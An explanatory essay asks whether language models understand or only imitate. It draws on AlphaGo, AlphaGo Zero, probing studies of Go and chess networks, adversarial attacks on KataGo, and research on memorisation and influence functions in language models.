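# Do language models understand, or only imitate? The comparison with AlphaGo

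## The question and how language models are trained

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Chatbots like ChatGPT are built around such a model. Developers train one by having it predict a vast amount of text written by people and adjusting it wherever it predicts badly. Researchers disagree about whether the resulting system understands language, at least in part, or only imitates people who do.

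Critics who say that language models only imitate sometimes compare them to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. They argue that AlphaGo produced the moves strong players make without understanding what the game is, and that a language model produces sentences in the same way.

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) carefully states the charge that language models only imitate. Suppose someone gives a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and it continues with "Neil Armstrong". In Shanahan's view, the person has really asked which words are most likely to follow that phrase, given the statistics of the public body of English text, rather than who walked on the Moon. The same is true when a model continues "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star", or completes a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went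 after the destruction of the ring with "the Shire". The model performs the same operation each time, even though the Moon landing is a fact about the world, the nursery rhyme hardly asserts anything, and the Shire is a place in a novel.

So a model that developers reward for matching human text has learned which move usually comes next, which is different from knowing what the moves are about. Shanahan argues that if knowing that "Burundi" tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" were the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda, then knowing that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle twinkle" would be the same as knowing that twinkle twinkle little, which is nonsense. He allows that a model contains knowledge in the sense that an encyclopedia does. The objection would stand even if the model named the right country every time, so better answers alone cannot refute it.

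### How a model predicts a sentence

Text reaches the model as a sequence of tokens. A token is a word, a part of a word or a punctuation mark, and each one has a number. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives an example in which a common tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, divides "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", numbered 359, 71 and 66291. A token need not mean anything by itself. Treating every token as a whole word is a harmless simplification for the sentence about the Moon.

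The model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. A series of layers then revises each vector based on the surrounding tokens. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" may at first carry features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then may lose the animal features if "baseball" appears earlier in the text. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. For "The first person to walk on the Moon was", it might give 0.90 to "Neil", 0.02 to "Buzz" and tiny amounts to tens of thousands of other tokens (these figures are invented).

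A separate piece of code then picks one token, either by taking the most probable one every time or by sampling, which means drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. With sampling, about one reply in ten would begin with something other than "Neil". The code adds the chosen token to the end of the text and runs the model again. If the token was "Neil", the text now ends in "was Neil", and "Armstrong" is close to certain to come next. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this loop, and a chatbot writes a whole essay using only this process. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against confusing the probabilities a model has learned with a particular text drawn from them. Bland prose, for instance, usually reflects a developer's choice of cautious settings, and other settings can bring out rarer patterns from the same model.

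Training uses the same prediction step on text whose continuation already exists. The parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the network, start with random values, and the model at first spreads its probability roughly evenly over the vocabulary. The training program feeds in the Moon sentence from some web page and looks up the probability that the model gave to "Neil", the token that came next. A measure of error called cross-entropy is large when that probability is small. The program then calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would have made "Neil" more probable, and moves the parameter a little in that direction. In practice, it makes one such correction for a large batch of predictions and repeats this across the whole collection of text.

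Nobody has to label the data, because the text itself supplies the right answer. Training does not check whether the sentence is true or prescribe how the network should arrive at its probabilities. Defenders of language models consider the second point very important.

### The stages of training

Developers call this first and largest stage pretraining. It produces a model that continues text, so the model may follow a question with another question, as web pages often do. Shanahan describes an early remedy in which the developer puts a hidden introduction before the user's question. The introduction describes a conversation between a person and a clever and knowledgeable AI agent, and includes a few sample questions and answers laid out like a play. This makes an answer the most probable continuation.

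Fine-tuning on demonstrations achieves the same end more reliably. The developers assemble a smaller set of instructions, each with a good response, and continue training the model on these pairs. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes this stage as the first step in adapting the model to what people want from it. This is imitation learning, in which a system learns to do what a demonstrator did in the same situation. As before, training changes a parameter if the change makes the demonstrator's next token more probable.

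In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the system tries actions, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. For a language model, an action is a piece of text the model itself produces. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and further training makes the kinds of responses they prefer more frequent. Developers also use reinforcement learning to make "reasoning" models, which generate intermediate tokens before they answer. For these models, the reward often comes from a program that checks the answer, as in arithmetic or computer code.

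The charge of imitation fits pretraining and fine-tuning on demonstrations best, because in both stages the model scores well only to the extent that it matches what somebody wrote. Reinforcement learning rewards output that is good by some standard, whether or not any person would have written it. How much this difference matters is debatable. Lin points out that the later stages change the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so they are substantive training rather than a removable filter. But reinforcement learning starts from a network that pretraining has already shaped, and human raters may reward what merely sounds right. Shanahan maintains that his point about the Moon sentence also holds after training on human feedback.

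### "Stochastic parrots" and a divided field

The best-known name for the charge that language models only imitate is "stochastic parrots", from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021). "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The paper defines a language model as a system trained to predict strings of text, and describes it as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data according to how they combine, without reference to meaning. The largest models it lists range from 175 billion parameters (OpenAI's GPT-3) to 1.57 trillion (Google's Switch-C), and Bender and her colleagues thought that even larger models would still work this way.

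Bender and colleagues gave several reasons. The training data contain only the form of language, the marks on the page, whereas a language pairs forms with meanings. Models had done well on tests of language understanding, but researchers who removed accidental cues from the questions had shown that this success depended on those cues. The output is fluent, but readers supply the coherence themselves, because people interpret words by imagining a speaker with beliefs and intentions, even when there is none. This explains why a conversation with a chatbot is weak evidence of understanding, though it leaves open whether better evidence exists.

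Most of the paper was about other issues, including the energy used in training, biases in internet text, and datasets too large to document. Lin notes that people now use the phrase without that wider critique, as a general account of what language models are.

By the following year, researchers were almost evenly split on whether language models could understand language. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, cite a survey of language-processing researchers on whether some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in a non-trivial sense. Of the 480 who answered, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. The question was about what is possible in principle, not whether the models of 2022 understood language. Those who argued that models understand pointed mostly to their performance on benchmarks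 and in conversation, and to its steady improvement as models grew. Their opponents replied that people have poor intuitions about what statistical correlations can achieve at such a scale, and that models can use the word "tickle" without ever having felt a tickle.

The dispute continues in 2026, and much of it is now about how to describe mixed evidence. A textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, concludes that neither "stochastic parrot" nor "full understander" fits the evidence. On their reading, training on text gives a model conceptual structure that mirrors parts of the world, but how the model uses this structure still depends partly on how probable a given wording is. Lin likewise thinks current models have substantial functional understanding in limited domains, roughly the ability to use information appropriately across tasks,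 but lack the embodied, experiential understanding that people have. *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (2026) allows that models may understand language "in their own ways".

Some recent work is still firmly sceptical. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that meaning and accountability lie only on the human side of a conversation with a model, because of what taking part in a language game requires. Since the argument is about the nature of participation, a more capable model would not refute it. By contrast, Melanie Mitchell, co-author of the 2022 survey of the debate, regards AI as an "alien intelligence" and thinks researchers lack adequate methods for measuring its cognition, according to the introduction to her interview in Quanta Magazine, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026).

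### Three questions inside the charge

The argument "It only predicts the next word, so it does not understand" treats three questions as one: what the training objective rewards, what the trained system computes, and whether that computation counts as understanding. Evidence can settle one of these questions without settling the others.

Pretraining rewards a model only for giving a higher probability to the token that came next, as the critics correctly say. Their description needs amending for models that have also gone through reinforcement learning, which now include the commonly used chatbots.

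Many different internal procedures could produce good predictions, so what the trained system computes is a separate, empirical question. A table of common phrases could complete "Twinkle twinkle" but would fail on a sentence that nobody had written before. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) disputes the word "just" by taking the reduction further. If we may describe a model only at the lowest level, then it does not even predict words, because it only does linear algebra. Anyone who rejects "number cruncher" as too crude because it leaves out the model's objective has accepted that higher-level descriptions can be correct, and then needs a reason to stop at "next-token predictor".

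Keller and Eisenmann offer an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favours only survival and reproduction, yet it has produced animals that defend territories and form social bonds. A simple objective can therefore produce complicated means of meeting it. The analogy shows only that this is possible. A simple objective may equally produce a large stock of shallow tricks, and researchers must examine a given model to find out which it has.

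Shanahan considered whether training might produce mechanisms worth calling knowledge or belief. He answered that whatever the mechanisms are, the bare model has no access to an external reality against which to measure its words. This reply sets a condition for using the word "belief" and doesn't predict what researchers will find inside a network. In a later clarification, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan objected to readers who had taken him for a reductionist and said that he prefers to ask how people use words, or ought to use them.

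Whether a computation counts as understanding depends partly on what one thinks understanding requires. Near the end of a chess game, a program can work through every continuation and prove that a certain move is best. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and reinforcement learning, denies that the program thereby understands the position, even if its explanation is identical to one a person would give, because computers have no self-awareness or identity. Nobody disputes that the program's computation is correct. Discoveries about the network inside a language model will not change the mind of a reader who accepts this criterion, but they should be decisive for a reader who thinks that understanding consists in having the right internal structure or being able to do certain things.

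The comparison with AlphaGo also assumes that the program learned Go by copying human players, which needs checking. *Language Has Two Parameters* (2026) notes that AlphaGo chose its moves with two neural networks and a tree search, and Lin writes that training against itself took the program into parts of the game that people had largely left unexplored. If so, AlphaGo is a poor example of a system that only reproduces human moves, and critics who deny that it understood Go need another reason.

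## What AlphaGo did besides predict human moves

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines. Players remove opposing stones that they completely surround, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. There are about 250 legal moves at a typical turn and about 150 turns in a game, so no computer can examine every continuation. A program has to narrow down the moves it considers and judge positions without playing the game to its end.

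AlphaGo used neural networks for both jobs. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described the version that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. DeepMind used a similar program with larger networks against Lee Sedol five months later.

### The policy network

The policy network takes a board position and assigns a probability to every legal move. DeepMind first trained it by imitation learning, using 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on the internet server KGS. Each training update made the human's move more probable, just as pretraining a language model makes the next token of a text more probable. DeepMind kept a million positions aside for testing. The best version of the network gave its highest probability to the human's move in 57.0% of them. The best result from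 any other research group was 44.4%.

A program made of this network alone would fit the critics' description, because it would play whatever strong players tend to play in similar positions. DeepMind then took a copy of the network and had it play against earlier versions of itself. After a win, training made each move the copy had chosen in that game a little more probable, and after a loss, a little less probable. The rules for changing the parameters in the two stages look almost the same:

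- Imitation: change ∝ gradient of log p(human's move)
- Reinforcement: change ∝ gradient of log p(network's own move) × z

The gradient is the direction in which to shift the parameters to make a move more probable, and z is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Under the first rule, a move counts as good because a person played it. Under the second, the network chooses the move, and only the result of the game determines whether training makes that move more or less probable.

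The copy won more than 80% of its games against the network that had only imitated people. It did not look ahead, yet it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that simulated 100,000 continuations before each move. An earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

### The value network

A second network, the value network, estimates who will win from a given position. DeepMind first trained it on the human games, and it memorised them. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result, so the network could do well in training by recognising the game. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones.

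Silver and colleagues solved the problem by generating 30 million games of self-play and taking one position from each. The error was then 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones, so the network was no longer relying on memory. It had learned to estimate the result if the improved policy network played both sides from a given position, which is information that no human game contains.

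### How the search chooses a move

AlphaGo combined the networks using Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations by running thousands of simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position at the edge. The program evaluates that position with the value network and by quickly playing the game out with a cruder move predictor. It then averages the two results and uses the average to update the estimated value of every move along the path.

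At each step down the tree, the simulation takes the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

Q is the move's average value so far, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). P is the probability the policy network assigned to the move, and c is a constant that DeepMind set to 5. "Total visits" counts the simulations that have passed through the position. The second term is a bonus that is larger for moves the policy network favours and shrinks as the search visits a move more often. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

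Suppose the policy network gives one move a probability of 0.50 and another a probability of 0.01, because strong players hardly ever choose it. The table shows what happens to the two moves during a search, using invented numbers.

| | Usual move | Rare move |
|---|---|---|
| Policy probability | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| **After 400 simulations:** visits | 249 | 4 |
| Average value | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Bonus | 0.20 | 0.20 |
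| Score | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| **After 10,000 simulations:** visits | 832 | 8,500 |
| Average value | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Bonus | 0.30 | 0.0006 |
| Score | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The rare move gets its first visits because an untried move has a large bonus. With no visits after 400 simulations, its bonus would be 1.00. After four visits it looks slightly better than the usual move, so the next simulation tries it again. If deeper simulations keep producing good results, its value rises, it gets most of the remaining visits, and AlphaGo plays it, even though the policy network gave it only a 1% chance of being a strong player's choice.

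Move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, the best-known move of this kind, surprised professional commentators. Predicting human play would not have been enough to choose it, but AlphaGo's estimates of who will win from a position can outweigh a low probability that a human would play the move.

Human habits still influenced which moves AlphaGo examined. If the policy network had given a move a probability of one in a million, the move's bonus after 10,000 simulations would be 0.0005, and the search would probably never try it. DeepMind also found that the search worked better with the probabilities from the imitation stage than with those from the stronger, self-trained copy. Silver and colleagues presumed this was because people choose a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning optimizes for the single best one. The finished program therefore used the imitating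 network to suggest moves and a value network trained on self-play to judge them. The crude predictor that played games out to the end had also learned from human moves.

DeepMind measured how much each part contributed by having incomplete versions of AlphaGo play in a tournament. They were rated on the Elo scale, where a player 230 points ahead wins about 79% of games. The policy network alone, which only imitated people, rated 1,517. Adding a search that evaluated positions only with the value network raised the rating to 2,177, while a search that used only the quick playouts instead raised it to 2,416. With both, AlphaGo rated 2,890, nearly 1,400 points above the policy network alone and close to Fan Hui's 2,908.

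### Removing the human games

On 12 March 2016, during AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, Yann LeCun congratulated DeepMind and asked whether it could get the same result "purely through reinforcement learning", without first training on games between people. LeCun was then head of AI research at Facebook, which was developing its own Go program. Digital Strategy Consulting (2016), a trade site, took him to mean that AlphaGo was just copying the best human moves. The site contrasted this with a blog post by Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, who had written that the goal was "to beat the best human players, not just mimic them" and that AlphaGo had discovered new strategies by playing against itself.

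LeCun also said that AlphaGo was not "true AI", and later accounts have merged this with his question about human games. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, an online companion to a book on AI risk, says his reason was that AlphaGo relied on supervised learning, meaning training on examples with known answers. Information Age's *DeepMind's AlphaGo victory not true AI, says Facebook's AI chief* quotes a different objection. Responding to a claim that true AI needed no more big breakthroughs, he said that most human and animal learning is unsupervised and that nobody yet knew how to reproduce it. Unsupervised learning means learning from unlabelled data, which also describes the pretraining of language models.

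*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind gave this program the rules of Go but no human games. One network produced both the move probabilities and the estimate of who would win, and its parameters started with random values.

AlphaGo Zero learned by repeating a cycle. In each position of a game against itself, it ran 1,600 simulations guided by the current network. The share of visits that each move received gave a new set of probabilities, which usually favoured stronger moves than the network's own. The program played according to these. Training then adjusted the network to reduce this error:

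error = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

Here v is the network's estimate of the result, z is the actual result, p(a) is the probability the network gave to move a, and π(a) is the probability the search gave to that move. (DeepMind also added a small penalty for large parameters.) A better network made the next round of searches stronger, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

The second term is cross-entropy, which is also used in pretraining language models. AlphaGo Zero's network therefore also learned by predicting moves, but these were recommended by its own search, not played by people. So a system that learns by prediction is not necessarily limited to human ability, because the limit depends on where its examples come from.

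After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning method but had started by learning from human games. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

DeepMind also tested imitation more directly by training a second network, with the same structure as AlphaGo Zero's, to predict the moves in the KGS games. On a separate collection of professional games, this network picked the professional's move 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero's network. Yet the self-taught AlphaGo Zero beat the human-trained player within its first 24 hours of training, so the better predictor of human moves was the weaker player.

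AlphaGo Zero generated about thirty times as many games as the KGS collection of 2016 contained, so the test does not show that a human game teaches less than a game of self-play. Silver and colleagues also wrote that the human-trained network was better at predicting who would win the professional games, but their table gives the self-taught network the lower error, 0.177 against 0.207. Neither point affects the result about moves.

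During training, AlphaGo Zero discovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer previously unknown variations. DeepMind (2017) described these as unconventional strategies and creative new moves. The program also learned some things in an unusual order. Human beginners learn early about the "ladder", a chain of captures that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered it only late in training.

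AlphaGo Zero settled LeCun's question about human games, at least for Go, but did not address his complaint about unsupervised learning. The result was possible because the program could perfectly simulate the consequences of any move and the rules of Go determined who had won. Most writing has no comparable rules for judging whether it succeeded.

### What Go and chess networks contain

The match results show how well these systems play, but not how the networks arrive at their probabilities. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) searched two Go networks for the concepts people use to discuss the game. One network had learned by imitating 228,000 human games and played at the level of a good amateur. The other, ELF OpenGo, had learned by reinforcement, like AlphaGo Zero.

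The data included 458,182 comments from a website where volunteers reviewed other players' games move by move. For each commented position, the researchers recorded the activity in every layer of both networks. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from that activity alone whether the comment mentioned a given term, such as "ko", a repeating pattern of captures. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random position whose comment contains the term above a random position whose comment doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

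The probes scored 0.91 on both networks for "pincer", an attack on a stone approaching a corner. For "ko" they scored 0.80 on the imitating network and 0.86 on the other, and for "eye", an empty space that a group surrounds, 0.67 and 0.73. Across all words, the two networks' scores had a correlation of 0.97. The probes detected Go terms better than ordinary words, and detected them better in the trained imitation network than in an untrained copy. Some low scores are due more to the comments than to the networks, since reviewers often don't mention an obvious eye.

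Imitation alone therefore produced much the same detectable concepts as reinforcement learning. This weakens the assumption that a system trained to copy moves contains only a record of moves. But Tomlin and colleagues did not claim that the networks use these concepts. A probe can find information that has no effect on a network's output, and only changing the network's internal activity can show whether it has one.

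*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, examined whether the policy network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero considers later moves internally or relies on heuristics, which are local rules about what usually works. Leela normally combines a network with tree search, but the researchers switched the search off. The policy network takes one position as input and produces move probabilities in a single pass, yet it has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

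In one chess puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The knight move is right only because of the rook move that follows. A network that judged moves only by their immediate appearance would not need to store anything important about h4.

The researchers changed the board slightly so that a different move was best, ran the network on the changed board, and copied its internal activity for a single square into a run on the original puzzle. Copying the activity for the third move's square, h4 in this example, reduced the probability of the correct first move by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 13%. Apart from the first move's square and the square they had changed, the most influential of the other squares had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%. The researchers also set to zero a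 single connection weight, out of about 1.5 million, that carried information from the third move's square to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. In positions where the network found a single best line, a probe identified the third move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy.

These interventions are strong evidence that the network uses information about future moves. They are weaker evidence about how often it does so, because Jenner and colleagues chose positions likely to need look-ahead. Starting with 900,000 puzzles, they kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a smaller version did not. Many of these involve sacrifices, and the results were weaker for puzzles in which the opponent's reply did not land on the same square as the first move. Leela may still play most ordinary positions by heuristics.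 Since developers train the networks in engines of this type to match the results of a search, the study does not show that copying human games would also produce look-ahead.

### A blind spot in superhuman programs

KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learned by self-play, much as AlphaGo Zero did. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network for its likely replies but could not inspect the network's parameters.

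The first attacker exploited a technicality by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. After the researchers blocked this trick, training produced an attack that exposed a flaw in how KataGo plays. The attacker leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones. It then threatens to capture the ring, and KataGo does not save it in time.

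KataGo lost 97% of games to this attack when it ran 4,096 simulations per move, which makes it much stronger than any human, and 72% when it ran 10 million. The attacker loses even to amateurs. The same attack worked against other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began to repair the weakness by starting a small fraction of the self-play games from positions containing such rings. The repaired versions defended well against the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against them. They also tried their own repair, alternately training the attacker and the defender over nine rounds. The table gives results from both groups of researchers.

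| Program attacked | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, before repair | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, repaired | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, repaired | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, repaired | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| Defender after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |

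All of these attacks used rings of stones. Another attacker beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games, at 512 simulations per move, by getting it to give away two stones for no benefit. Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, a different design for processing images, but ring attacks beat that too. The repairs made attacks harder, particularly when the program searched more, but none removed the weakness.

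Any fixed player may have weak points that an opponent could find with so much practice, and Wang and colleagues expected KataGo to have some because perfect play in Go is out of reach. But people can easily learn to defend against this attack, and they can handle the variants that defeated the repaired programs about as easily. Training against one kind of ring only partly protected the programs against the next. This suggests that KataGo learned a way of judging whether stones are safe that works for the shapes common in self-play but fails for rings, whereas a person would apply the same general idea to both.

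Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause. A program that only plays against an opponent that is equally strong and plays the same way may have little chance to discover a mistake they both make. Copying people cannot be the cause, since KataGo learned from its own games.

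## What it means to copy a distribution

Unlike KataGo, a language model in pretraining learns from what people wrote, so in some sense it copies them. "Copying" can mean at least three things: replaying stored text, reproducing how often short sequences of words occur, or matching the probability of every possible continuation given all the preceding text.

Replaying recorded text requires only storage. A system that worked this way would search its records for the text so far and print whatever came next, so it would fail on any sentence that wasn't in its records.

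An n-gram model predicts the next word by counting sequences of n words in its training text. With n = 3, it estimates each word's probability from how often that word followed the previous two. After "The country to the south of Rwanda is", such a model uses only "Rwanda is", so it would make the same prediction if "south" were "north". It can produce sentences that appear nowhere in its training text, but they stop making sense after a few words. The phrase "stochastic parrot" describes an n-gram model well.

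A larger n takes in more context, but the possible sequences soon outnumber the tokens in the training data. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion sequences of three tokens, about eight times the number of tokens in a training set of 15 trillion. So even at n = 3, most possible sequences have a count of zero.

Pretraining pushes a model toward the full distribution, in which the probability of the next token can depend on anything earlier in the text. Matching it can be very hard. After "4,817 × 326 =", people with calculators usually write 1,570,342. A model that matched the distribution would have to give most of its probability to the right product, both here and for any other multiplication that might appear in a text. This would not settle whether the model had stored the answers or calculated them.

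### Cross-entropy and its minimum

The loss is the number that training tries to reduce, and for a language model it is the cross-entropy. Let p(x) be the probability that token x comes next in the source of the text, and q(x) the probability the model gives it. Then:

cross-entropy = −Σ p(x) log q(x) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the data, −Σ p(x) log p(x), which measures how unpredictable the text is in itself. D(p‖q) is the divergence of the model from the data, Σ p(x) log (p(x)/q(x)), which is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. Training cannot change the entropy, so it can lower the loss only by reducing the divergence. The loss reaches its minimum, H(p), when q equals p.

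Suppose that "Would you like some" continues with "tea" 75% of the time and "coffee" 25% of the time. The table gives the loss of three models in bits.

| Model's probabilities for tea and coffee | Entropy | Divergence | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.94 |

A model that gives "tea" a higher probability than the source does has a higher loss than one that matches the source. The same is true if the two continuations are a popular myth and the truth. If three-quarters of writers repeat the myth, the model with the lowest loss also repeats it three-quarters of the time.

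Cross-entropy also measures how well a model can compress text. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, can store a token in about −log₂ q(x) bits, where q(x) is the probability the model gives that token, so text the model predicts well takes less space to store. Researchers use this connection to measure how much a model has memorised.

### What the loss leaves open

The formula assumes a known p, but developers have only a finite collection of text. Almost every long passage in it occurs only once, with a single continuation. A model that matched the collection perfectly would give that continuation a probability of 1, so it would reproduce the collection. Developers don't want this, so they also measure the loss on text they kept out of training.

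The training loss is an average over prefixes, where a prefix is the text before the token to be predicted:

loss = Σ p(prefix) × (cross-entropy of the prediction after that prefix)

If a prefix never occurs in the training text, its p(prefix) is zero and it adds nothing to the sum. Two models could have the same training loss and give entirely different answers after such a prefix. Their answers depend on how each model generalises, which depends on the design of the network and the training procedure.

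Nearly all prefixes of any length are of this kind. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, sequences of length 20, while a training set of 15 trillion tokens contains at most 15 trillion of them. Most of the possible sequences are gibberish, but even the sensible ones far outnumber those in the training set. If each token had only ten reasonable successors, there would be 10²⁰ sensible sequences, more than six million times as many as the training set could contain. No training set could fill the lookup table of every possible conversation that philosophers use in thought experiments. Lin therefore describes the result of pretraining as an approximation to the conditional distribution of language, "not a table of canned completions".

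We can't tell what a network will do from how much it could memorise. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes experiments from 2017 in which researchers trained networks on examples with random labels. The networks learned the labels perfectly, which they could do only by rote. Networks of the same design trained on the real labels did well on new examples, although earlier theory had led researchers to expect that a network able to memorise all its training examples would generalise badly.

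Games offer a clean test because a program can check whether a move is legal. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) removed certain kinds of position from the training data of a network that learned to imitate a chess engine's moves. The network still chose legal moves in those positions 90% to 99.6% of the time.

### How much text a model can store

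*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of a text a model has memorised by how many fewer bits it takes to store the text using the model, after subtracting the saving that general patterns could explain. Without the subtraction, the measure would count too much as memorised. For example, a model that can do arithmetic shortens the sentence that gives the value of 2¹⁰⁰, even if that sentence was never in its training data.

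To measure capacity, the researchers trained models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it held 704 bits, and no string helped to predict another. A model could therefore encode a string in fewer than 704 bits only by memorizing some of it. The researchers increased the number of strings until the total amount a model memorized stopped rising. Across models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters, this limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter.

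If the same rate holds for a model of 8 billion parameters, it can store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves one bit of storage for every 520 tokens. They put the training text at about 7 terabytes on disk, nearly 2,000 times the model's capacity. The 7-terabyte figure seems low, since it allows less than half a byte per token. At roughly four characters per token, the plain text would be about 60 terabytes.

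The estimate applies a rate measured on small models to a model 400 times larger than the largest of them, and other methods give different rates. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li that used invented facts and found about 2 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris and colleagues' approach with random labels and found about 0.8. Lower rates strengthen the conclusion. Even the file containing all 8 billion parameters is only about 32 gigabytes, so no version of this model could contain its whole training text.

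A language model could contain parts of its training text. At half a megabyte per book, 3.6 gigabytes is enough for about 7,000 books, and Lin notes that language models reproduce boilerplate and famous passages. Morris and colleagues tested verbatim recall by giving models the first 32 tokens of a 64-token passage and checking whether they completed it exactly. When the training set was very small, the models completed every passage. As the set grew, the rate fell until it was almost the same as for passages the models had never seen. The passages they still completed were ones that anyone with a good knowledge of English text might complete, so these successes were not evidence of storage.

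The researchers had removed duplicates from the text, and the result applies only to passages that occur once. A well-known speech may appear on thousands of web pages, which gives a model thousands of chances to store it.

The models began to perform better on new text once the training data exceeded their capacity. Morris and colleagues theorize that a model that cannot store every passage separately has to use what the passages have in common. If they are right, the amount of text makes a model less likely to replay it.

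### Tracing an answer to its sources

A model that stores only a small part of what it read could still answer questions by recalling the relevant passage. The most direct test would be to remove a document from the training data, train the model again and see whether its answer changed, but this takes far too much computation. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024) instead uses influence functions, which estimate the effect without retraining. They estimate how giving a document slightly more weight in training would have shifted the model's parameters, and how that shift would have changed the probability of the answer.

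They studied two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 that required simple mathematics. The mathematical questions covered two-step arithmetic like (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations. The researchers ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each answer, then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer.

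| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

For mathematics, the influential documents tended to show how to do that type of problem. For example, a page of code that computes the slope between two points influenced the answers to many slope questions with different numbers. Code or formulas for the slope appeared among the 100 most influential documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. The answers to most factual questions each depended on a different set of documents.

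These models therefore seem to recall facts and apply procedures, a distinction that the charge of copying misses. The main weakness of the evidence is that the 5 million documents were only a sample of the training data, and documents containing the answers to the mathematical questions might have been too rare to appear in it. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely, because they found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in sampled documents that had little influence. But the mathematics was easy, the researchers chose tasks that the models already did well, and they don't claim that models never retrieve an answer to a reasoning question.

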